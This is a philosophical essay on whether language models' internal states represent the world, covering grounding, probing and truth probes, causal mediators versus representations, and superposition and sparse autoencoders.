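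Agreement between models is weaker evidence. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", that large models come to arrange their inputs in similar ways because they all approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that similarity between two models does not determine what either is about. Gröger and colleagues also showed in 2026 that accidental matches become more common as models grow. After they controlled for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some local ones remained.

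### What a model trained on text can be about

The suspicion that a system could track words without connecting them to things predates today's language models. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more symbols. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a similar question by imagining a very clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies in place of one of the castaways. Its messages mention coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal to one.

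The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about the world outside language. The state must have a suitable causal or informational relation to things in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think text meets the first condition, because the people who write it live in the world and respond to it. People likewise learn about quarks and ancient cities from books and instruments. Williams doubts that the link is good enough, since people constantly write about absent, past and invented things, and the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. Text can be a poor guide to what is nearby, as Williams says, and still be a good guide to lasting facts, such as that coconuts grow on palms.

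The second condition causes more trouble. Most language models first learn to predict the next word, and this training rewards predicting whatever word came next, whether or not the text is true. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and that for a while most people keep writing "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict text.

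Developers then train most chatbots further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the rest of the training. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if raters prefer accurate answers, the internal states that remain after this training remain because they carry information about the world. Williams agrees that this kind of training can give a model tasks in which success depends on the facts.

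*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, draws a different conclusion from the same family of theories. On its account, the activations of a model trained only on prediction represent co-occurrence statistics, and further training redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in text and ratings. The Kraków case helps show why someone might hold this view. Raters who have missed the news will reward "Warsaw" and mark down "Kraków", so training follows their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. The frog's case is different because whether it gets food doesn't depend on a rater's beliefs.

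The two sides disagree partly about how far back to trace the selection. A rater approves an answer because she believes it, and often believes it because it is true. Tracing the selection only to her belief leads to the ICML paper's conclusion, while tracing it to the fact leads to Coelho Mollo and Millière's. The choice resembles the one between saying a state is about a dog and saying it is about the light the dog reflects. One reasonable test is whether the facts explain the raters' judgements. They do for capital cities and sums, which raters can check, but often do not for obscure or disputed matters. On that test, a single model could have states about the world in some subjects and about human opinion in others.

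The sides also disagree about whether a system can get its functions through other people. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals without language, which selection shaped through feeding and fleeing. Language models, on this view, are selected for adequate language, and it is the raters who have the connection with the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) similarly doubts that training can produce functions directed at particular things in the world, although it accepts that indirect causal links are common in human speech too. A strict version of Cojocariu's premise would be hard to accept, because a child who learns from a book which mushrooms are poisonous has had no contact with the poison, yet her fear of a death cap is still about death caps.

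The remaining disagreement is over what a system's overall task implies about its inner states. A model could represent the world as a means of predicting text. Williams gives the example of a model continuing a text in the voice of someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively than in their argument about human preferences, that prediction alone can select for such states in closed domains like board games, as with Othello-GPT. Shai and colleagues, whose experiment Goldstein and Levinstein describe, trained transformers on sequences generated by a hidden process. The activations formed the geometric pattern that theory predicts for an ideal observer's estimates of the hidden state. So a model that learns only from the order of symbols may represent more than that order.

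Williams proposes an experiment to decide the matter for a given model. Facts and word statistics sometimes differ. For example, people probably mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra. An experimenter could edit the activations to match either the real pattern of capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which edit improves performance more. Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They pushed activations for cities towards or away from the values that a probe associated with their true coordinates, then asked which country each city was in. Pushing them away greatly reduced accuracy, and pushing them closer improved it a little. But they did not try the corresponding edit for word statistics. They also scored the answers against the facts, while Williams thinks the right standard for models trained only on prediction, as theirs were, is probable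 text.

Adding a camera or a body to a model would not automatically settle what its internal states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that receives pixels may learn only patterns in pixels, and that a language model that issues commands to a separate robot controller gains nothing from the robot's movements. They find recent robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, more interesting because training preserves some of their states for helping to choose actions that succeed in the world. They also warn that the contents of a network's states may not match human concepts at all.

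### Testing for misrepresentation

Researchers disagree about whether language models represent cities, but grammatical number is a property of language itself, so a test for error about number can set aside the dispute over grounding. Millière and Buckner describe such a test for a model that reads "The key to the cabinets" and wrongly predicts "are".

1. Apply a probe for the number of the subject to the model's vector. If the probe reads "singular", the state was right and the fault lies later in the network. If it reads "plural", the state may have caused the mistake.
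2. Change the vector just enough for the probe to read "singular", and leave other information intact as far as possible.
3. Let the run continue. If the model now predicts "is", the wrong state probably produced the wrong verb.

For a linear probe, the smallest edit that reverses its answer with equal confidence is twice the one that erases it:

$$h' = h - 2\,\frac{w \cdot h + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

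If the faulty vector is (0.8, 0.1), the two-unit probe with *w* = (2, 1) and *b* = −0.5 computes a sum of 1.2 and gives a plural subject a probability of 0.77. The edit moves the vector to (−0.16, −0.38), which changes the sum to −1.2 and lowers the probability to 0.23.

Millière and Buckner call a positive result defeasible evidence of misrepresentation, meaning that further findings could overturn it. Interpreting the result as misrepresentation also depends on a theory of content, which the experiment cannot provide. Suppose the state actually represents the grammatical number of the nearest noun. "Cabinets" is plural, so the state was correct, and the error came from later layers that used it to choose a verb. Changing the state to "singular" would also correct the verb in this case. The two hypotheses predict the same result at every step and differ only on whether the state was wrong.

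The history of selection can often determine whether a state represents the subject or the noun nearest the verb. In ordinary text, verbs agree with their subjects even when another noun comes between, so training rewards a state for tracking the subject and penalises it for tracking the nearer noun. But in Ahuja and colleagues' training text, the verb always came directly after its subject, so training would have rewarded both kinds of tracking equally. For those models, a strict selection theorist has to leave the content undetermined or let the models' behaviour after training help determine it.

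### Truth probes and standards for belief

A truth probe is meant to detect, from a model's activations, whether the model treats a statement as true. Such a state would be close to a belief, and researchers could compare it with what the model writes. The accuracy of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes fell sharply on negated statements. This is a new form of the disjunction problem. In plain statements, being true always coincides with being true once any "not" is removed, so a probe trained only on those can learn either property. If it learns the second and gets 90% of plain statements right, it will get about 10% of the negated ones right. Adding negated statements to the training set separates the two properties, but truth may still coincide there with something else, such as what most people would accept.

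Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards in 2024 that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief:

- **Accuracy.** It should track the truth.
- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and meaning. If the state gives "Paris is the capital of France" a probability of 0.9, it should give the negation 0.1.
- **Uniformity.** The same decoding method should work in different domains, for instance on chemistry as well as geography.
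- **Use.** The model should rely on the state to produce its output.

They argue that current methods do not meet these standards. The negation result is a failure of coherence, and shows why accuracy on one set of statements is weak evidence. Accuracy is also an awkward standard because beliefs can be false, and a probe trained on correct labels scores lower whenever it accurately detects a false belief. The verb test suggests a way around this problem. If a model asserts that Sydney is Australia's capital, researchers could check whether the probe reads that claim as true, then edit the internal state and see whether the model withdraws the claim.

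Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for internal representations in language models is strong, but they leave open whether any of these are beliefs. On nearly every theory, beliefs also involve stable dispositions to act, but a model's answers can change with the wording of a question. According to Millière and Buckner, Keeling and Street concluded in 2025 that the three usual ways of measuring a model's confidence all fail. A model's stated confidence varies because it generates text partly at random. Agreement between repeated answers depends on settings that the user controls. The probability of the next word is not the probability of a claim, since a model certain that the capital of France is Paris might begin its answer with "Paris", "The" or "It".

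In 2025 David Chalmers proposed propositional interpretability, a research programme that aims to find what he calls generalised propositional attitudes. These are states that relate a system to a claim much as believing or wanting does, but they need not have all the features that beliefs and desires have in people. Researchers could then ask what claims a network's states express before deciding whether it has a mind.

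A newer method seems to suit this programme. In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported on activation oracles, which are language models trained to take a network's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, these oracles worked well on kinds of cases they had not been trained on, and uncovered undesirable behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. An oracle's answer is a claim in words, which offers more than a probe's label. But an oracle is far more powerful than a linear probe and has learned a great deal of its own, so its answer that a network treats a statement as true may reflect the oracle's judgement rather than the network's.

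## Whether calling these states representations explains anything more

In a toilet cistern, a float rises with the water and shuts the valve when the tank is full. The float's height carries information about the water level and controls the valve, and if the float sticks at the top, the tank stays empty. One could say the float represents the level, and misrepresents it when it sticks. But a plumber who knows how the lever joins the float to the valve can predict what the mechanism will do, and repair it, without that description. Perhaps neural networks are similar, and once we have a full causal account of them, calling their states representations explains nothing more.

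### Relays

William Ramsey raised this problem for the sciences of the mind in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). As *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* explains, he thinks of representation as a job description that a state has to meet by what it does in the system. A passing fly causes a state in a frog that triggers the frog's tongue, but a relay could do that job, since it only requires linking a cause to an effect. To count as a representation, a state must do its job by standing for something. A street map, for example, gets a driver to the station because its lines stand for streets, and nobody could explain why the map is useful without saying so.

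Few of the states that scientists call representations pass this test. *Metaphor and Truth*, Tonneau's (2011) review of the book, reports that Ramsey accepts only the structured representations of the computational theory of mind, which explains thinking as operations on symbols. Other uses of the word are closer to the idea of a receptor, a converter of signals or a causal go-between. An edge detector with working connections is a receptor in this sense. Ramsey would not count it as a representation, although it carries information, affects the output and, on some theories, has a history that allows it to be wrong.

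Machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" even more freely. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, as Sprevak and Fallon summarise them, hold that the machine-learning concept is fundamentally different from the one in cognitive science, although people commonly assume that AI systems have the same kind of representations that cognitive scientists posit in brains. If Poth and Schuster are right, a report that a network has learned "good representations" of faces is no evidence that it represents faces in the psychologist's sense, just as a physicist's claim that someone holding up a heavy box does no work is no evidence that the person isn't tired.

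The difference in concepts doesn't show that the states differ. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies the same conditions for representation, namely information, use and possible error, to a child and an artificial network that do the same task. A network's state could meet the psychologist's standard even if the engineer who found it had a looser one in mind. Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa, writing in the same journal issue as Poth and Schuster, defend a loose concept of representation in neuroscience because it leaves scientists several options while they are still building their theories.

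### Causal mediators

A causal mediator, such as the float, is an internal state through which an input affects an output, whether or not it represents anything. Ramsey and the neuroscientist John Krakauer have recently used this idea against proposed tests for representations in the brain. In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, they argue that proponents of these tests overstate the benefits of positing representations, since describing the states as mediators explains and predicts equally well. They want a higher standard of evidence, based, for example, on how higher-level computations use the state.

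Their argument applies directly to experiments on language models. Patching and erasure show that a state is a mediator, meaning that it lies on the causal path from the text to the prediction. An experimenter who erases grammatical number from BERT and finds that it predicts verbs less accurately can report the result in terms of mediators.

Yetman defends representational explanations of language models, but mainly against the alternative that the models work like look-up tables. One of his cases is a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples that paired colour names with RGB codes, which specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue. All the examples came from one part of the colour spectrum, and the researchers then asked about codes from another part. The correct name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared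 with 13% when the researchers paired names and codes at random. They also tried a rotated version, in which each name had a new code but the distances and directions between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36% on this version, where a memorised list of colours would have been little help.

Yetman concludes that the model had learned a representation of how colours are arranged. Some critics of language models would call its method approximate retrieval, in which a system handles a new input by matching it to stored ones with similar features. Such a system could translate "kitty" into French as *chaton* because "kitty" shares pairs of letters with "kitten". Yetman replies that the categories into which the system sorts its inputs are representations of features. Ramsey would be unlikely to accept this, because a category that responds to pairs of letters looks like another receptor.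 The model's states could therefore still be mediators even if it doesn't use a look-up table.

Yetman's argument from range is a stronger objection to mediators. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder from many places and in many conditions. An explanation in terms of its muscles and neurons would differ for each route, but the explanation that it represents the feeder as its goal and represents the space around it covers them all. Likewise, a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. Yetman therefore objects to Harding defining representation relative to one task. If a state represents something, the fact that it does so should help explain every behaviour for which that thing matters.

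In *The Evidence for Representations*, Aizawa defends a different kind of inference, from behaviour to unobserved states. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner complained in 1957 that psychologists invent ideas with exactly the properties needed to explain what people say. Aizawa replies that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley relied on similar inferences in their Nobel Prize-winning work on the nerve impulse. He calls this abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis because it explains the evidence. Abduction also has a good record with representations. In 1948 Edward Tolman inferred from the way rats ran through mazes that they had cognitive maps, and in 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from cells in the hippocampus that seemed to represent a rat's position.

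Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network, so they do not need to infer the states themselves. They still have to infer what a state stands for, which fits the view that Drayson (2025) defends about neuroscience in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*. An explanation that uses content might be preferable because it covers more behaviour. But Krakauer and Ramsey offer a rival explanation, and Aizawa says his account of abduction includes no theory of how to choose between rivals. He also leaves open how scientists should combine behavioural evidence with recordings from single cells.

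### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan accepts that brains contain vehicles but denies that their content is part of the scientific theory. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe the position she takes in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). One mapping identifies certain physical states of the brain as vehicles, and a second maps the vehicles to a mathematical function that the brain computes. Scientists then add an "intentional gloss", a description of what the vehicles are about. The gloss connects the computation to the ability they want to explain, but on Egan's view it describes no real relation between brain and world.

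The edge detector only computes a function of two brightness values. If an engineer connected it to two microphones instead, it would compute the same function of two loudness values. People would then say it detects a louder sound on the left rather than an edge, although nothing inside the unit would have changed.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs the argument behind this. For Egan, content explains something only if it meets two requirements. It must be essential, meaning that scientists tell states apart partly by their content and that a change in content would change the system itself. It must also be naturalistic, meaning that some natural relation fixes it rather than the scientist's convenience. Egan thinks content meets neither requirement. The microphones illustrate the first failure, and cells in a brain region that responds to faces illustrate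 the second. The activity of these cells also varies with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line, but on Egan's account the scientist writes "face" because readers care about faces.

Heemskerk accepts both requirements and argues that some neuroscience meets them, citing Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition. He thinks that what a system can distinguish and decode limits what its states can be about. If a brain reliably distinguishes faces from two dots above a line, and its later processing depends on the difference, "two dots above a line" is the wrong description of the state, whatever the scientist prefers. This weakens Egan's second premise, although several contents may remain possible where the system draws no distinction.

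Mace and Roskies object to a different part of the view. They write that vehicles "do not come pre-packaged". Experimenters look for neural signals that correlate with something they already take to be the content, such as a cue or a feature of a stimulus, and revise the vehicle and the content together. They may start with the firing rate of one cell and end with the timing of signals across a whole population. If nobody can identify the vehicles without assigning content, it seems odd to treat the vehicles as real and the content as commentary. Mace and Roskies suspect Egan will have to become either a pragmatist or a realist about both.

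The objection applies to artificial networks too, even though researchers can read all their activations. Methods for locating a particular variable in a network usually begin with a hypothesis about what the variable stands for. Egan could still reply that the finished theory doesn't need that hypothesis, because once researchers have found a direction in the activations, they can specify it as a list of numbers. Mace and Roskies allow that a theory without such hypotheses might eventually be possible, but they think it would misdescribe the science.

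Others think representational language is useful because it directs attention. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) points out that neuroscientists want to know how perception links an animal to its surroundings, so the object in front of the animal matters more to them than the chain of signals in between. Saying that a cell represents an edge picks out the edge as the relevant cause. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* gives the example of the rat's place cells, which scientists describe as representing the rat's location, even though the cells' activity also varies with where it is about to turn. The paper argues that singling out location in this way helps scientists build causal models of the brain, whether or not there is a property called representation. This is close to Egan's view of what the gloss is for, except that it makes the language part of how the explanation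 works.

### One network, two explanations

An experiment on a small network shows how much depends on this choice. It uses a task that David Premack introduced in 1983 for studying animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, also holds within the second. The correct answer is "yes" for two diamonds followed by two smiling faces. It is also "yes" for a diamond and a square followed by a smiling face and a frowning face, because the objects differ in both pairs. The correct answer is "no" for two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning face.

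Geiger and colleagues found that ordinary training can teach a network to do this task on new objects, provided that a pattern across many units stands for each object. They then looked inside the network for the obvious procedure, which is to decide whether the first two objects match, decide whether the second two match, and compare the results. No group of units corresponded to either of the first two decisions. But when they rotated the space of activations in one layer, measuring the same vectors along new directions, they found a state for each decision that worked as the procedure required.

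A simpler network wired by hand shows what such a state might look like. Suppose that a single number codes each object, and that two units receive the numbers for the second pair:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_3 - x_4), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_4 - x_3)$$

With a smile coded as 0.7 and a frown as 0.2, two smiles give (0, 0), while a smile and a frown give (0.5, 0). The units are equal only when the objects match. Call this pair of activations *S*. Its effect on the answer can be explained in two ways:

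| | *S* as a causal mediator | *S* as a representation |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation** | Some inputs make the two units equal and others make them unequal. Later units answer "yes" or "no" depending on this and on a similar state for the first pair. | *S* represents whether the second two objects match. Later units compare it with a representation of whether the first two match. |
| **Prediction if an experimenter changes *S* from equal to unequal** | The answer changes. | The answer changes. |
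| **Prediction for two arrows, which the network has never seen** | None, unless the explanation adds what the tested inputs have in common. | The units will be equal if both arrows point up, and unequal if one points down. |
| **Description of a wrong answer that *S* causes** | An unusual input put *S* in that state. | *S* misrepresented the pair. |

The arrows show how the two explanations differ. Two up arrows coded as 0.4 make both units zero, so the hand-wired network gets them right. Another network might have stored the matching pairs of faces one by one, and it would behave the same on every face but fail on arrows. A list of causes and effects for the faces fits both networks, but "*S* represents whether the objects match" is true only of the hand-wired one. Similarly, if a child succeeded with faces but failed with arrows, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that her internal state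 at best represented sameness within a limited domain.

Larger models provide some evidence that this kind of prediction works. In one task, a language model has to decide whether a price lies between two numbers. Huang and colleagues varied details such as the currency and found that locating the model's internal variables helped predict its performance on variants where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model succeeded when it handled the new price with the procedure it already had.

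A defender of mediators can match the prediction about arrows by adding that the two units are equal whenever the two objects match. So can Egan, because her version of the theory, as Heemskerk quotes it, includes reliable links between internal states and properties of the world under normal conditions. The prediction therefore comes from the generalisation about matching objects, and Krakauer and Ramsey are right that the word "represents" adds nothing to it. But the mediator explanation yields the prediction only by describing *S* in terms of the same property that the representational explanation gives as the content of *S*.

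Error is harder to translate. Suppose a trained network treats a circle and a slightly squashed circle as matching. It may be judging sameness and have made a mistake, or it may be following, without error, a procedure that has an exception for that pair. The second hypothesis fits the network's behaviour perfectly, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the first may still explain more, because it is simpler or because the larger system tends to correct such answers. Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, argues that learning from mistakes requires states that can misrepresent. That is persuasive for an animal that notices its own failures. During a network's training, however, the correction comes from labels that people supply. Anyone who knows the labels and the training rule can therefore predict, without attributing an error to *S*, that the exception will tend to disappear.

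Yetman's argument from range suggests a sharper test, which would provide the evidence Krakauer and Ramsey demand about how a state is consumed. The small network uses *S* in only one way, but a language model uses grammatical number in several. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb must be plural, and a later sentence must refer to the keys as "they" rather than "it". An experimenter who has located the state through its effect on verbs could change it from plural to singular and look at the pronoun. If the state represents the number of the subject, and other parts of the network rely on it, the pronoun should also change, with no further training. A mediator explanation based on the verb experiments makes no prediction about pronouns.

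In Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Zina Ward sets a similar requirement. She separates a motor command that represents its outcome from a mere trigger by asking whether the state is detachable from any one behaviour. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, also lists detachability among his conditions, along with resemblance, the guidance of action and the detection of errors. The pronoun test would be informative either way. If changing the state altered only the verb, the state would look more like the float in the cistern, a link in one mechanism that happens to vary with the number of the subject. That result would need careful interpretation, though, because BERT encodes number separately for nouns and for verbs, and a model might also keep a separate copy for pronouns.

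## The form representations take: neurons, directions and sparse features

To change a model's representation of grammatical number, an experimenter has to choose whether to edit the activation of one unit, a direction across many units, or a more complicated pattern. Lasri and colleagues erased directions from BERT's activations. If BERT had stored number in another form, they might have found nothing, however heavily the model relied on it.

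Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, set out three hypotheses about the form that information takes. On the neuron hypothesis, single units (which researchers often call neurons) carry it. On the linear hypothesis, the carriers are linear subspaces, meaning single directions or the flat spaces that several directions span. On the non-linear hypothesis, any pattern of activations could carry it. Reading a property from an activation vector *h* would then take one of these forms:

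$$h_i \quad \text{(neuron)}, \qquad w \cdot h \quad \text{(direction)}, \qquad g(h) \quad \text{(any pattern)}$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of one unit, *w* is a list of weights and *g* is any function. A single unit is a direction whose weights are all zero except one, and a direction is a simple function. So a unit that clearly encodes something is compatible with all three hypotheses. Only a case where one of them fails can distinguish them, such as a property that some direction encodes but no single unit does.

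### Single units

Interpreting a network would be easiest if each unit stood for one thing, and some units come close. Andrej Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single unit in a language model could carry meaningful information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study in which Bau and colleagues found interpretable units and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them. Sutter and colleagues add some indirect evidence by noting that trained networks contain units with activations far outside the normal range. If all directions were equivalent, we would not expect extreme values to collect on individual units.

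But many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that even when a unit is selective, its selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to its importance for the task. Similarly, in the brain, Rigotti and colleagues could still decode the details of a task from a population of prefrontal cortex cells after leaving out every cell that was selective on its own. In Geiger and colleagues' same-or-different network, the two intermediate decisions also showed up only along rotated directions. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit, direction or circuit as a hypothesis to test, which seems right given these mixed findings.

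### Fitting more features than units

It is reasonable to expect networks to encode properties as directions, because a unit's weighted sum can read any direction in the previous layer in a single step, whether or not that direction lines up with a unit. BERT's encoding of number and Othello-GPT's encoding of "mine" and "yours" are both examples. They show that networks encode some properties as directions, but are far from showing that networks encode every property this way.

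A network with *n* units has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to keep track of far more than *n* things. Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed an answer in 2022, the superposition hypothesis. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n$$

where *x* is the activation vector, each *f<sub>j</sub>* is the direction for one feature, and *a<sub>j</sub>* is how strongly that feature is present. There are many more features than units, but nearly all the *a<sub>j</sub>* are zero for any given input.

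The smallest interesting case has three features, A, B and C, and two units. Give the features unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

$$f_A = (1,\, 0), \qquad f_B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad f_C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of a feature's vector with the activations gives a reading of that feature. Any two of the three vectors have a dot product of −0.5, so each active feature interferes with the readings of the other two. Replacing negative readings with zero, as many units do, removes some of this interference.

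| Active features | Activations | Readings for A, B, C | After clipping at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, and B at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered exactly. When two are active at full strength, each is recovered at half strength. A weak feature is lost when a strong one is also active, and three features at full strength cancel out completely. How much these errors matter depends on how rare the features are. If each is active in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 0.7% of inputs. If each is active in half of inputs, that rises to 50%. Superposition therefore works well only for features that are usually absent, just as most topics are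 absent from any given sentence. Adding dimensions also reduces the interference, since two random unit vectors in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.1 in size.

The example also explains polysemantic units. The first unit responds to all three features, and the second has an activation of 0.87 for B and −0.87 for C. Someone who studied the units one at a time would find a confusing mix of features in each, although each feature has its own direction.

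### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers don't know a real network's features beforehand, so they need a method that finds the directions without labels. The most popular is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector *x* into a long list *z* of mostly zero strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from a dictionary of directions *d<sub>j</sub>*:

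$$z = \max(0,\; W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j + c$$

Training adjusts the encoder's weights *W*, the dictionary and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by the constant λ, that keeps the code sparse. TopK versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest strengths. Researchers then look at the texts that most strongly activate each dictionary entry and describe what they have in common. Early dictionaries contained entries for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and companies soon trained much larger ones on models such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

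This objective does not refer to the network's own units of computation. A dictionary could consist of exactly the three vectors above, with the simple clipped readings as its strengths. When A and B are both active, it rebuilds *f<sub>A</sub>* + *f<sub>B</sub>* at half its length, for an error of 0.25 and a penalty of λ. If we add a fourth entry that points along *f<sub>A</sub>* + *f<sub>B</sub>*, and raise the encoder's thresholds so that only this entry responds to the pair, the error falls to zero and the penalty is still λ. This lowers the loss, but the dictionary now contains an "A-and-B" entry for which the original system had no separate feature.

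*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect with colours and shapes. A dictionary with one entry for each of three colours and three shapes has six entries, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine entries, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger dictionary's code is sparser but no more faithful to a network that computes colour and shape separately.

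### Whether the entries are the network's own

Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries capture information that smaller ones miss. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, and added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some of the added entries improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it had been missing information. For instance, the dictionary of 1,536 entries had an entry for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary of 768 had nothing like it. Other added entries made the reconstructions worse because they duplicated entries already there.

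Leask and colleagues then trained another sparse autoencoder on the entries of a large dictionary, to see whether those entries could be broken into smaller parts. The entry for Albert Einstein split into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The decomposition accounted for only about 55% of the variation among the entries' directions. Still, a language model that saw only the descriptions of the parts picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. They conclude that no single size of dictionary yields a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task. They studied two fairly small models and no very large dictionaries.

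Dictionaries of the same size differ too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights, and matched each entry in one with its best counterpart in the other. They counted an entry as shared if the matched directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries on a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had about 131,000 entries. Some of the unshared entries had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose recommend regarding a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations instead of a list of the features the model uses.

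These percentages depend heavily on the method. Dictionaries trained with the sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, and agreement rose with longer training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) also reports a rise with training, under a stricter threshold (a cosine of 0.9). Overlap between runs with different starting weights reached about 20% after 200 million activations. So low agreement partly reflects short training. But when runs began from identical weights and saw the data in a different order, overlap fell to 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training converges on one correct dictionary.

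*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers the best defence so far. The researchers trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry reappeared. Most entries recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The unstable entries mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Deleting them barely affected the reconstructions or GPT-2's predictions. This was true even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable entries as stable ones, to make up for how rarely the unstable ones are active.

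The unstable entries also spanned much the same region of the activation space in every run. Two perpendicular arrows on a sheet of paper span the whole sheet, and so does the same pair turned by 45 degrees, although neither new arrow matches an old one. On this account, each run produces different axes for much the same region. This preserves a version of the linear hypothesis in which subspaces are the vehicles of representation, but it doesn't support reading each unstable entry as one thing the network represents. The shared region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, so the agreement between runs is less impressive than it would be for a plane.

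### Interpretable entries from random networks

Another way to test the method is to apply it to networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained sparse autoencoders on both versions. A language model described each sampled entry, then used the description to predict which words would activate that entry. For the larger models, its predictions were about as good on the random networks as on the trained ones.

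This result is less damaging to sparse autoencoders than it sounds. A random network still receives the same vector each time a given word appears, and its activations keep much of that regularity, so a dictionary entry for one word is genuine and easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues replaced the word vectors with new noise at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance. They also found that the number of different words activating each entry grew with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random networks, entries tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. The dictionaries therefore differ between trained and random networks, but the standard score does not detect the difference.

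Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features much more common than others. All four designs explained 71% of the variation in the data. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common. Sparse autoencoders can therefore find the true features, but good reconstruction is not evidence that they have.

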